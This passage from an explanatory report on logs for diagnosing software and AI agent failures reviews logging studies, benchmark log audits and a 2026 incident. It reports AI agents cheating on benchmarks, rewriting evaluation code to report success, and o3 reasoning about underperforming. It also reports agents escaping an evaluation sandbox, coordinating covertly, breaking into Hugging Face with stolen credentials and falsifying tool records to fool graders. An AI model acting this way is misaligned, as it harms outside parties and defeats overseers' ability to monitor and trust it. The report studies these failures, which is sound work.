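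The reasoning also cannot replace a record of the inputs. Chen and colleagues note that some Who&When logs already contained pieces of reasoning, and argue that the more important omission was the information each component received. They did not test the effect of removing only the reasoning text, so nobody knows how much it added.

The same caution applies to a language model's explanation of why it blames a particular step, since that is also model-written text. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion got unreliable automated readings of their logs. An engineer can check a violation from AgentRx or a link from DeFA against the original trace, so these are more useful than a verdict alone.

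### Human investigators and log formats

These experiments measure whether software agrees with expert labels. No team has given similar engineers different versions of the same log and compared how quickly or accurately they found the cause. Annotators spent between 20 and 24 minutes labelling each AgentRx run, but no second group worked with poorer logs or without automated help, so these times don't show whether either makes a difference. A tool that names the wrong step half the time could still save an engineer work by narrowing the search, or waste time by sending them to the wrong place.

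Deng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a practical test. They fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for agents. The agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. This suggests that better diagnoses can lead to better repairs, at least when software makes the repairs.

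No study compares standard log formats either. Chen and colleagues used their own JSON layout, and AgentRx converts every log into its own format. Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 traces from another collection without changing its main code, and report that a new agent system needs only a small converter. A common format would save developers from writing these converters. Testing whether it also leads to better diagnoses would require recording the same runs in two formats that contain the same information.

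All of the benchmarks also start with runs already known to have failed. The engineer in the refund case knew about the failure only because the customer complained.

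## Studies of logging in working software and in agents

Programmers have written log messages into conventional software for decades, so researchers can compare those messages with thousands of failures that users reported and developers later explained. The computer scientist Ding Yuan led three early studies of this kind, on how programmers edit their log messages, how often a failure leaves no message, and what the logs contain when a system that runs on many machines fails.

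### Log messages that programmers had to correct

Yuan, Park and Zhou (2012), in *Characterizing Logging Practices in Open-Source Software*, examined four widely used servers: the web server Apache, the remote-login program OpenSSH, the database PostgreSQL and the web cache Squid. Together they had 1.1 million lines of code. About one line in 30 was logging code, and 18% of all revisions changed it.

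The researchers used these later edits as evidence that a message had been wrong or incomplete. They set aside edits that only kept a message consistent with other code, for example after someone renamed a variable. The remaining third were afterthoughts, and 36% of the messages had needed at least one. In these afterthoughts, programmers mainly changed:

- the wording (45%), which in over a third of these cases had not matched what the program was doing;
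- the recorded values (27%), usually by adding one;
- the severity level (26%), which determines whether a message appears under normal settings.

An engineer who had spent an afternoon investigating the fifty-cent refund might well make such an edit by adding the unit to the line `refund ok payment=pay_812 amount=50`.

Chen and Jiang (2016), in *Characterizing logging practices in Java-based open source software projects*, repeated the study on 21 Java projects. They also found that about a fifth of revisions changed logging code, but 36% of those changes deleted or moved log statements, compared with 2% in the original study. A program that searches logs for a particular message can therefore stop working after an update.

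Yuan, Park and Zhou counted edits to existing log statements but not newly added ones, so their results give little idea of how often log statements were missing.

### Failures that left no message

In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012) measured those gaps. They randomly sampled 250 failures from 2,246 that the developers of five programs had fixed. The programs were Apache, Squid, PostgreSQL, Subversion (which stores versions of code) and Coreutils (a set of basic file commands). Four people spent four months reading the reports, discussions and code, and each failure was examined separately by two of them.

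They counted a failure as logged if the program reached any log statement between the original fault and the visible symptom, whether or not the message was helpful. Even by this generous measure, only 108 of the 250 failures (43%) were logged. The share depended heavily on what the program did when something went wrong:

| What the program did | Failures | With a log message |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an error and stopped | 113 | 102 |
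| Detected an error, continued and handled it wrongly | 41 | 6 |
| Detected no error before the failure | 96 | 0 |

Programs nearly always left a message when they stopped but seldom did when they kept running. In 69 of the 250 failures, the user got an incorrect result, and the program left a message in only two of those cases. These incorrect results are the closest equivalent to the fifty-cent refund, and they suggest that silent failures were common long before agents.

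Many of the gaps would have been easy to fill. In 46 of the 142 failures without a message, the program had detected an error but not recorded it. A routine check, such as testing whether the operating system had refused a request, would have caught another 39. In one case, Squid kept running out of file descriptors, the slots that a program uses for open files and connections. Its developers exchanged 45 rounds of messages with the user who reported the problem. They then added a statement that recorded failed connections to a name server, and quickly found the cause.

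No routine check would have caught the other 57 failures, because a programmer would have had to know the right answer to detect them. Catching the refund would also require knowing the right answer.

The team then built Errlog, a tool that searches source code for common kinds of error and adds a log statement wherever one is missing. It also learns which conditions a project's programmers usally log. The team could test Errlog on 238 failures. In its standard setting, it raised the share with a relevant message from 41% to 75% and slowed the programs by an average of 1.4%. These results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the team had derived the list of common errors from the same set of failures. But across ten programs, five of them new to the study, Errlog reproduced 84% of the log statements that programmers had written.

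Errlog's overhead is low partly because it samples. When a statement runs repeatedly in the same context, Errlog records only the first, second, fourth and eighth occurrences, and so on. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a missing entry therefore does not prove that the program never reached that statement. Operators who store only a sample of their agents' traces face the same problem when they check whether a step happened.

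### Logs from systems that run on many machines

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) found considerably better logs. It examined 198 failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. In 76% of the failures, the log contained an explicit message about the failure, and in 84% it contained every event needed to trigger it.

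The researchers suggest that developers log more in such systems because they are harder to debug, can more easily handle the extra work, and pass messages between machines, which provides natural points for logging. The samples also differ, because the 2014 study included only failures that the projects marked as serious. The two percentages therefore don't show that logging improved between 2012 and 2014.

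Finding the relevant lines was still hard. The team reproduced 73 of the failures with the fewest machines and smallest workload possible, and the median run still printed 824 messages. The events that led to errors were often logged as ordinary information, so an engineer can't find them by filtering for errors and has to read almost everything. Agent traces have the same problem, as Huo and colleagues note that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them unrelated to a given failure.

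For a log message to help, a person or program must also act on it. Of the 198 failures, 48 cut off all or most users, and 92% of those followed an error that the software had detected but handled badly. In a quarter of the 48, the code ignored the error or only logged it. HBase, for example, lost data while splitting a table that had grown too large. It removed the old section, failed to create the new ones, wrote "split failed" in the log and continued. The developers fixed this by making HBase try again.

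None of the failures in the 2014 study depended on the contents of a user's data. Repeating the right kinds of event in the right order, such as starting a server and then writing a file, was enough to make 74% of them occur every time. An agent's behaviour does depend on the contents, so the refund agent might have sent the right amount if the customer had written "5000 cents" rather than "$50". A log that lists events but omits the text, as OpenTelemetry's default settings do, would have been enough to reproduce most of the 2014 failures but would rarely be enough to replay an agent's run.

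### Whether logged failures are easier to diagnose

In the 2012 study of 250 failures, Yuan and colleagues also compared how long developers took to fix failures with and without a log message. They measured the time from the user's report to the correct patch in Apache, Squid and PostgreSQL. The median time was 1.4 to 3 times shorter with a message, and 2.2 times shorter on average. In their study of log edits, Yuan, Park and Zhou repeat the 2.2 figure from this comparison without measuring it again, and cite a similar result by Jiang and colleagues for commercial systems.

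This is a correlation, and the failures with messages may have been easier to repair. Yuan and colleagues mention this possibility but say they know of no evidence for it. In the three programs they compared, however, the program detected an error and stopped in 63 of the 68 logged failures but in only 7 of the 92 unlogged ones. A program that stops at an error usually stops near the fault, while one that returns a wrong answer may give no hint of where to look. Some of the faster repairs probably came from this difference rather than from the messages.

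The time to a patch also includes more than diagnosis. A report may wait weeks because nobody considers it urgent, and a developer who knows the cause may still need days to write and test the fix.

Chen and Jiang did not find the same benefit. They wrote a program to recognize log messages in bug reports and applied it to 81,245 reports from their 21 projects. Reports with log messages took a median of 17 days to resolve, compared with 14 days for those without. With so many reports, the difference was statistically significant, but they classed its size as negligible. The direction of the difference also varied by project. In Maven, the median was 4 days with logs and 46 without, while in ActiveMQ it was 57 days with logs and 12 without.

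*Demystifying the Challenges and Benefits of Analyzing User-Reported Logs in Bug Reports* (Chen, Chen and Wang, 2020) studied 8,848 bug reports from ten Java systems and again found that reports with logs took longer to resolve. The logs included stack traces, which list the functions that were running when an error occurred. Depending on the system, the median resolution time was 3 to 91 days with logs and 1 to 25 days without.

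These later results do not show that logs slow developers down, because difficult bugs accumulate logs. Only 6% of the reports in Chen and Jiang's study contained log messages, and users have little reason to attach them when reporting a simple problem such as a misspelled button. They are more likely to attach logs when a problem is puzzling, and developers often ask for more if the first ones don't explain it. The 2012 comparison avoided part of this problem because the researchers checked the code to see whether the program had reached a log statement, but it had the opposite bias, towards failures that were easy to detect.

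In the 2020 study, 73% of the reports with logs that the team could analyse included log output from at least one of the classes (units of Java code) that developers later changed. On average, though, the logs pointed to only 44% of the changed classes. Many logs recorded the visible failure but not the earlier events that caused it. Similarly, when automated methods are used to diagnose agent failures, early mistakes are the hardest to find.

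### A controlled test with twenty programmers

Yuan and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems. They asked 20 experienced programmers to repair five real failures in Apache, Squid and Coreutils. For each failure, a random half of the programmers received the messages that Errlog would have produced. Everyone had the source code, a description of the symptom and a full set of debugging tools. The researchers recorded a time of 40 minutes for anyone who had not repaired a failure by then.

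Programmers with the messages took an average of 10.4 minutes, about 60% less than the 25.7 minutes taken by those without them. Both groups worked on the same failures, so the difference cannot be due to one group having easier ones.

The benefit varied with the failure. The added messages saved the most time, about 74%, when Apache could not open a file because of a typo in its configuration. Some programmers without the message that the file did not exist began to debug the code. Messages also saved about 72% of the time on a Squid failure that participants could not reproduce. They made no statistically significant difference for an Apache crash that participants could reproduce, because participants found the fault fairly quickly with a debugger.

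This pattern suggests that logs matter most when nobody can reproduce the failure, which is often the case with agents. But the experiment is a weaker guide to agents in other respects, because the researchers chose the five failures and the added messages described errors that ordinary code could detect. A message that reads "file not found" nearly identifies the cause. A full trace of the refund contains no such message, so the engineer still has to work out that the tool uses cents.

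Researchers could reuse this design for agents by giving half of the engineers full traces and the other half only the outputs. The ablation on TraceElephant was a similar comparison, but it used a language model instead of engineers.

### Log statements in the code that agents write

Agents now write some of the software whose logs engineers will have to read. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined the log statements that coding agents put into other programs, but not the logs of the agents' own runs. The two kinds of log are connected in practice, because an agent might depend on a refund service that another agent wrote.

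The researchers compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from agents with 3,276 from people. The requests came from 81 popular open-source projects written mainly in Python, Java, JavaScript or TypeScript. The researchers found log statements by searching for typical commands such as `logger.info`, and a manual check showed that this method was 96% precise. They dropped four projects in which neither agents nor people had changed any logging.

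In 45 of the remaining 77 projects (58.4%), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. But in projects where both added log statements, agents added 30% more per 1,000 lines of code. Agents handled error messages much as people did but were less consistent with messages about normal operation. These messages matter for diagnosis because, in the systems in the 2014 study, they often recorded the events that triggered a failure.

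Developers rarely told agents how to log. The researchers looked for instructions in task descriptions, review comments and the files that projects keep for agents, and found that only 4.7% concerned logging. Agents failed to follow what the paper calls constructive requests 67% of the time, however specific the request was. The 67% may be based on fairly few cases, because such requests were rare. Developers may have given more instructions in private chats, which the researchers could not see.

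People made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging in the agents' code. They usually fixed the problem without mentioning it in a review, so the agents got no feedback and the project kept no record of what had been wrong. Ouatiti and colleagues call these developers "silent janitors" and suggest that projects may need automatic checks to enforce logging rules, because instructions in ordinary language had so little effect.

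Some of these figures need careful interpretation. People and agents may have worked on different kinds of task, and some tasks, such as changing documentation, need no log statements. In JavaScript, the search also counted `console.log`, which programmers often use for a quick test and then forget to remove. The paper is dated April but lists July 2026 as the end of data collection, so the July date must be a mistake. Most importantly, the researchers counted log statements but did not test whether the ones agents wrote helped anyone diagnose a failure.

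### What the logs of benchmark runs revealed

Developers often judge an agent by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software marks as passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from benchmark runs and compared their findings with reports from other evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. They collected many cases in which the score was misleading and the log showed why.

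Some scores were too high because agents had found ways around the task that could not be detected from a correct final answer alone. In cybersecurity tests, agents were supposed to uncover secret strings but found them in blog posts about the same challenges. Agents that were meant to repair software found the existing repair in later versions of the code in the project's history. Others reproduced research figures by reading them from a text file without running the analysis, or altered the evaluation code so that it always reported success.

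Other scores were too low, and the fault lay in the benchmark or the scaffold:

| Benchmark | What the logs revealed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST, software tasks from METR | a bug in the scoring code | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CORE-Bench, reproducing published research | limits on numerical answers that were too strict | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks | pass^5 nearly 50% too low for leading agents |

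The airline result comes from Kirgis and colleagues' own case study. Because pass^5 requires five successes in five attempts, a single ambiguous instruction can make an agent fail the whole task. A developer who saw only the low score might have spent months improving the model when the task descriptions needed correcting. The researchers therefore recommend that a log also include what the grading software received, the rules it applied and its decision.

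In the cited reports, errors in using tools accounted for 50% or more of failed tasks on some benchmarks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. The AgentRx study found that invalid tool calls rarely cause a lasting failure. These findings are compatible because the benchmark reports appear to use a much broader category, which includes tools that are missing or do not work.

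Reasoning text is a useful warning when it appears, and in a few runs it was the most important evidence. In one run, OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would be penalized. In another, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered it.

These cases show that scores can mislead and that logs can reveal why. They don't show how often this happens, because Kirgis and colleagues chose examples to support an argument rather than sampling runs at random. Several of the researchers also work for organizations that make log-analysis software, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Some of their examples don't depend on a log. For instance, project maintainers would have rejected half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and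 they could tell this from the submitted code.

### From collected failures to failure rates

Other researchers have sorted agents' failures into recurring types. MAST is a taxonomy of how teams of agents fail, based on their execution traces. Bouzenia and colleagues identified recurring unproductive patterns in 120 traces of single agents. Huo and colleagues, who describe both studies, argue that such work helps developers decide what to record, where to add safeguards and where a person should check the agent's work.

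Several commercial platforms let developers inspect an agent's reasoning and tool calls step by step, but Huo and colleagues observe that developers rarely turn these inspections into automated tests. An engineer who finds the fifty-cent refund in a trace may correct that one definition and never add a test that compares refunds with requests. Another tool whose definition omits the unit could then fail in the same way.

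An operator also cannot use a taxonomy to learn how common each type of failure is in its own service. The frequencies in a taxonomy depend on which runs the researchers collected, and the most easily noticed failures are the most likely to be included. Bug databases have the same limitation because they contain only problems that somebody reported. The 2012 and 2014 studies also left out failures that developers never fixed. Benchmark runs partly avoid this problem because every task has an expected answer, which a shop does not have for its customers' requests.

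Many customers who receive fifty cents instead of $50 will complain, but some will not check their statements, and their runs will stay in the log as successes. To estimate how often this happens, the shop would have to keep customers' requests, draw a random sample of all its runs, and compare each request with the payment provider's record. If it checked 300 refunds and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%.

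## The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI to work out what about 1,200 agents had done before and during a break-in at Hugging Face. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much to read by hand in that time. Hugging Face and OpenAI also published their own reconstructions. The three accounts draw on different records, so comparing them gives a fairly good idea of what agent logs can and cannot establish after a serious incident.

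### How the agents got in

In July, OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. On 10 July they found Hugging Face users' login credentials already exposed online. By the afternoon of 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they took private data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

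The messages were semantic misuse on a large scale. An agent wrote a message by creating a folder in Artifactory with the text as its name, which required no more permission than installing a package. Other steps depended on bugs that made software accept requests it should have refused. For those steps, a correct specification would have helped only if the code had enforced it.

### Three reconstructions from different records

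| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used | Alerts, service records and transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with chain of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Covers OpenAI's response | no | yes | no |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and says the company used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. The security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes its main figures in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026): about 17,600 recovered actions, which Hugging Face sorted into about 6,280 clusters.

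Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of these actions failed. One of its employees, Adrien Carreira, noticed that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a test mode, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign of some caution, but an intruder might also use test mode to learn what a stolen credential allows. Investigators cannot tell which explanation is right from a list of actions alone.

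The outside investigators, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had access to the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an agent that had a key that let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The agent wrote that doing so would be unethical and outside its task, and as far as the investigators know, it did neither, but it kept using stolen credentials. They found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. The transcripts therefore give some support to Carreira's reading, but they also show that the agents exercised little restraint overall.

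### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's own records contained signs of trouble long before July:

| Date | What OpenAI's systems or staff detected | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | The report does not say |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | Let the evaluation continue |
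| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of Artifactory, found after an outage | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | Began to stop ExploitGym |

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because the logging, the detection and much of the diagnosis worked. The staff who responded identified the evaluation behind the scan and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. More detailed logs would not have changed much, since the people who read the evidence understood much of it but misjudged how serious the situation was.

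When staff investigated the outage eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found, but agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI's table of key events lists no further alert until 19 July, eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. That alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own incident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports the same sequence from a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference, writing that the company recognized the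 connection to the intrusion only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of its models' chain of thought. It reports that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, and it does not report how many false alarms the system raises. That number matters because staff received a real alarm on 27 June and still let the run continue.

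### Missing times and missing pieces

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received included approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told them it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore could not tell which of two agents had made a discovery first, or whether an agent had acted before or after reading a message.

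The investigators estimated the times of transcript entries from the points where an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at the 40th entry in its transcript and 10:30 at the 100th. The method puts the 60th entry at 10:10, as if every entry had taken half a minute. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were correct to within a few minutes.

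Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the run. Sometimes an agent's workspace had reset and erased the recent record, and some transcripts stopped before the agent did. The agents had chosen their own names on the message board, so the investigators had to search the transcripts for the action that created a message to find out which run had written it. If the infrastructure had attached a run identifier to each entry, as tracing standards recommend, the investigators could simply have looked up the run.

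The board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then held administrator rights over Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

### Records that agents falsified

Agents had falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts. They wrongly believed that the benchmark's grading software would check their transcripts for cheating, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to fool that software, not people.

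All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognize. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a well-made false entry would be hard to spot, and their automated search had missed at least one case they knew about. They expect the true share of falsified entries to be somewhat higher than what they found.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict Wijk and colleagues. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if those logs were a different copy from the one the investigators received. But Wijk and colleagues believed that they had the authoritative transcripts. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own on the same day, and neither report resolves the discrepancy. This matters because OpenAI now relies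 more heavily on automated monitors to catch future incidents.

A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the software stored them, but a record kept by another party might have. If an agent's trace shows a refund of 5000 cents and the payment company's log shows 50, an engineer can see that one of them is wrong without knowing what caused the error.

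### AI agents as readers of the logs

There were more than a thousand long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents had used the same model, and the rest ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filters at first obstructed the work because the transcripts were full of hacking, and OpenAI had to provide access without the filters.

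The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records.

The AI readers also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. One attacking agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no instance of a reader lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

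The investigators think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that they could not have carried out the investigation in the time available without AI. They checked samples by hand, but the messages were hard to understand out of context and the AI reports were often hard to follow. Unlike researchers using failure attribution benchmarks, they had no expert labels to compare with the AI's verdicts.

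Reading the transcripts used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to other analyses. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A small company with a similar incident would probably have to choose a fraction of its logs to read, and the history of this investigation shows how much that choice can matter.

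### What a fuller set of transcripts changed

OpenAI at first planned a single visit and then invited the investigators back twice:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

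OpenAI had picked the first 285 by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which could miss activity it didn't already know to look for. For the last visit, it instead selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location.

The investigators discovered the gap because they had two records of the same events. They drew random messages from the board and looked for the run that had written each one. In the first set, they found the run behind 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and a more careful search by OpenAI found 6. When they repeated this with the larger set and 100 messages of all kinds, they found the exact action behind 93, traced another six to an agent without finding the action, and could not trace one. With a sample of this size, the true share of messages that can be matched to an exact action could plausibly be from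 about 86% to 97%. Any operator that keeps two separately written logs could run the same check without knowing what went wrong.

The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some records. They could also sort the board's messages by project and work out the order of events by then, whereas their first draft had said that they could not draw confident conclusions. This is some of the best evidence from a real incident that fuller logs improve a diagnosis, and it agrees with the TraceElephant experiment. However, comparing the visits does not isolate the effect of the logs, because the investigators also had more time and better tools by the third.

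### Findings that more than one record supports

The best-supported finding is that the two companies' incidents were connected. Hugging Face and OpenAI had been investigating separately, each with its own records. The same stolen credentials, the address of OpenAI's Artifactory, and the same account at the outside storage service appeared in both investigations.

The order of the main events is also well supported. Here are the times that Wijk and colleagues give beside those in OpenAI's table, all in UTC:

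| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first reveals internal data, 11 July | around 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | around 16:00 | 16:07 |

The agreement between the two accounts is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both use OpenAI's data and Wijk and colleagues relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack. Hugging Face's records give firmer support for the account of how the attack ended. The last action in Hugging Face's timeline was at 14:14 on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering the same day that their stolen keys no longer worked.

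There is also good evidence that many agents took part, because the messages on the board match actions in the transcripts. The summary in Hugging Face's timeline uses the singular "the agent" throughout. This may only be a manner of speaking, but a company on the receiving end of an attack has little means of telling one busy agent from 700.

### Findings that stayed uncertain

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grading software worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible, and a stolen solution would have been no use to them.

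The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI reader labelled 97 of them as interested in the grading software and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to name one main motive, it chose the grading software for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent's chain of thought also does not reliably show what caused its actions. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, so their conclusion is probably more accurate than Hugging Face's, but the proportions are rough.

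Some smaller facts are also unsettled. Wijk and colleagues write that two of the credentials the agent found on 10 July worked, while OpenAI counts 14. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect, but do not know, that some outside process ended the runs, and OpenAI's report does not explain why they stopped. An ordinary scheduling log that recorded who or what ended each run might well show the cause.

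Nobody outside OpenAI could test any explanation by replay. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented replay, the best way to test causes.

In a related experiment, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products. If the result is correct, the instructions and the code around the model contributed a great deal to the behaviour. The result is preliminary, and no one outside OpenAI has checked it.

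### The terms on which outsiders could investigate

OpenAI controlled both what the outside investigators could examine and what they could publish, which is an obvious objection to their report. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The agreed questions also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded. As a result, the account of the 27 June alert comes from OpenAI alone, and no outsider has examined how staff decided to continue.

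OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained over 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 and had them paraphrase the rest. It removed various figures, such as how often workspaces reset, so readers cannot check some of the calculations.

Wijk and colleagues answer part of this objection in the report itself. At the start, they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. They took no payment beyond the free credits. They acknowledge that some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings. They also argue that OpenAI was unusually open,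 since it shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was under way.

The record of the visits supports both sides. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit, but it paid for more, which made the report considerably better. However, the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to ask for it. On 3 August they requested a broader set of transcripts and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, and supplied most of what they wanted only after further analysis had shown how much was missing.

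In late July, METR had set out the questions that an independent inquiry into such an incident should cover. This investigation did not cover three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. To answer these, investigators would need transcripts from before and after the two and a half weeks that OpenAI allowed, records of the model's training, and permission to run experiments on the model. They would also need a way to confirm that the data was complete, such as the test with random messages used here. OpenAI does discuss training in its own report. It found, for instance, that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common over one training run, in part because some had earned the model a reward, but readers cannot yet verify this independently.

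### Recording an event and noticing it

OpenAI's systems stored evidence of the attack while it was happening. In the transcripts, some agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, and the board held thousands of messages about the break-in. No one connected this evidence with the break-in until 20 July. No agent told a person what was happening, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so.

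Two other cases from 2026 involved longer delays. In June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organizations, in some cases as early as April.

| Incident | When it happened | When a company knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, as seen by Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 13 July |
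| Hugging Face break-in, as seen by OpenAI | From 11 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | June | August |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | Some in April | By 30 July |

These intervals only approximate how long detection took. The date for Anthropic is its disclosure date, and the company may have known earlier. But each event must have been recorded somewhere, because people were able to date it weeks or months later. Detection was delayed because nobody had looked at those records, or because the people who looked did not see what they meant.

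Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did, although it had far less information about the agents. The intrusion was easier to recognize on Hugging Face's side because unexpected commands on a production server are plainly wrong. For OpenAI, the same activity was a small part of a very large test in which agents were supposed to attack software. An operator that tests agents on hacking cannot treat every hacking attempt as an alarm. It needs a kind of machine-checkable constraint that applies to a whole run instead of a single field: a record of which targets the run may touch, in a form that a program can compare with the agents' actual connections.

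### Why these cases cannot give a rate

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, or 58%, joined the attack. The share of all agents was much smaller. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, although the published report does not give the exact number. If there were at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. The 7% of transcripts with falsified records also cannot be generalized to all agents, because OpenAI selected those transcripts for their connection with the attack or the board.

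The agents were also not independent of one another, since almost all of them ran the same model, and they read the same messages and recruited each other. The 700 participants in this attack are therefore closer to one observation than to 700, and they provide little evidence of how often a new group of agents in a different setting would do the same.

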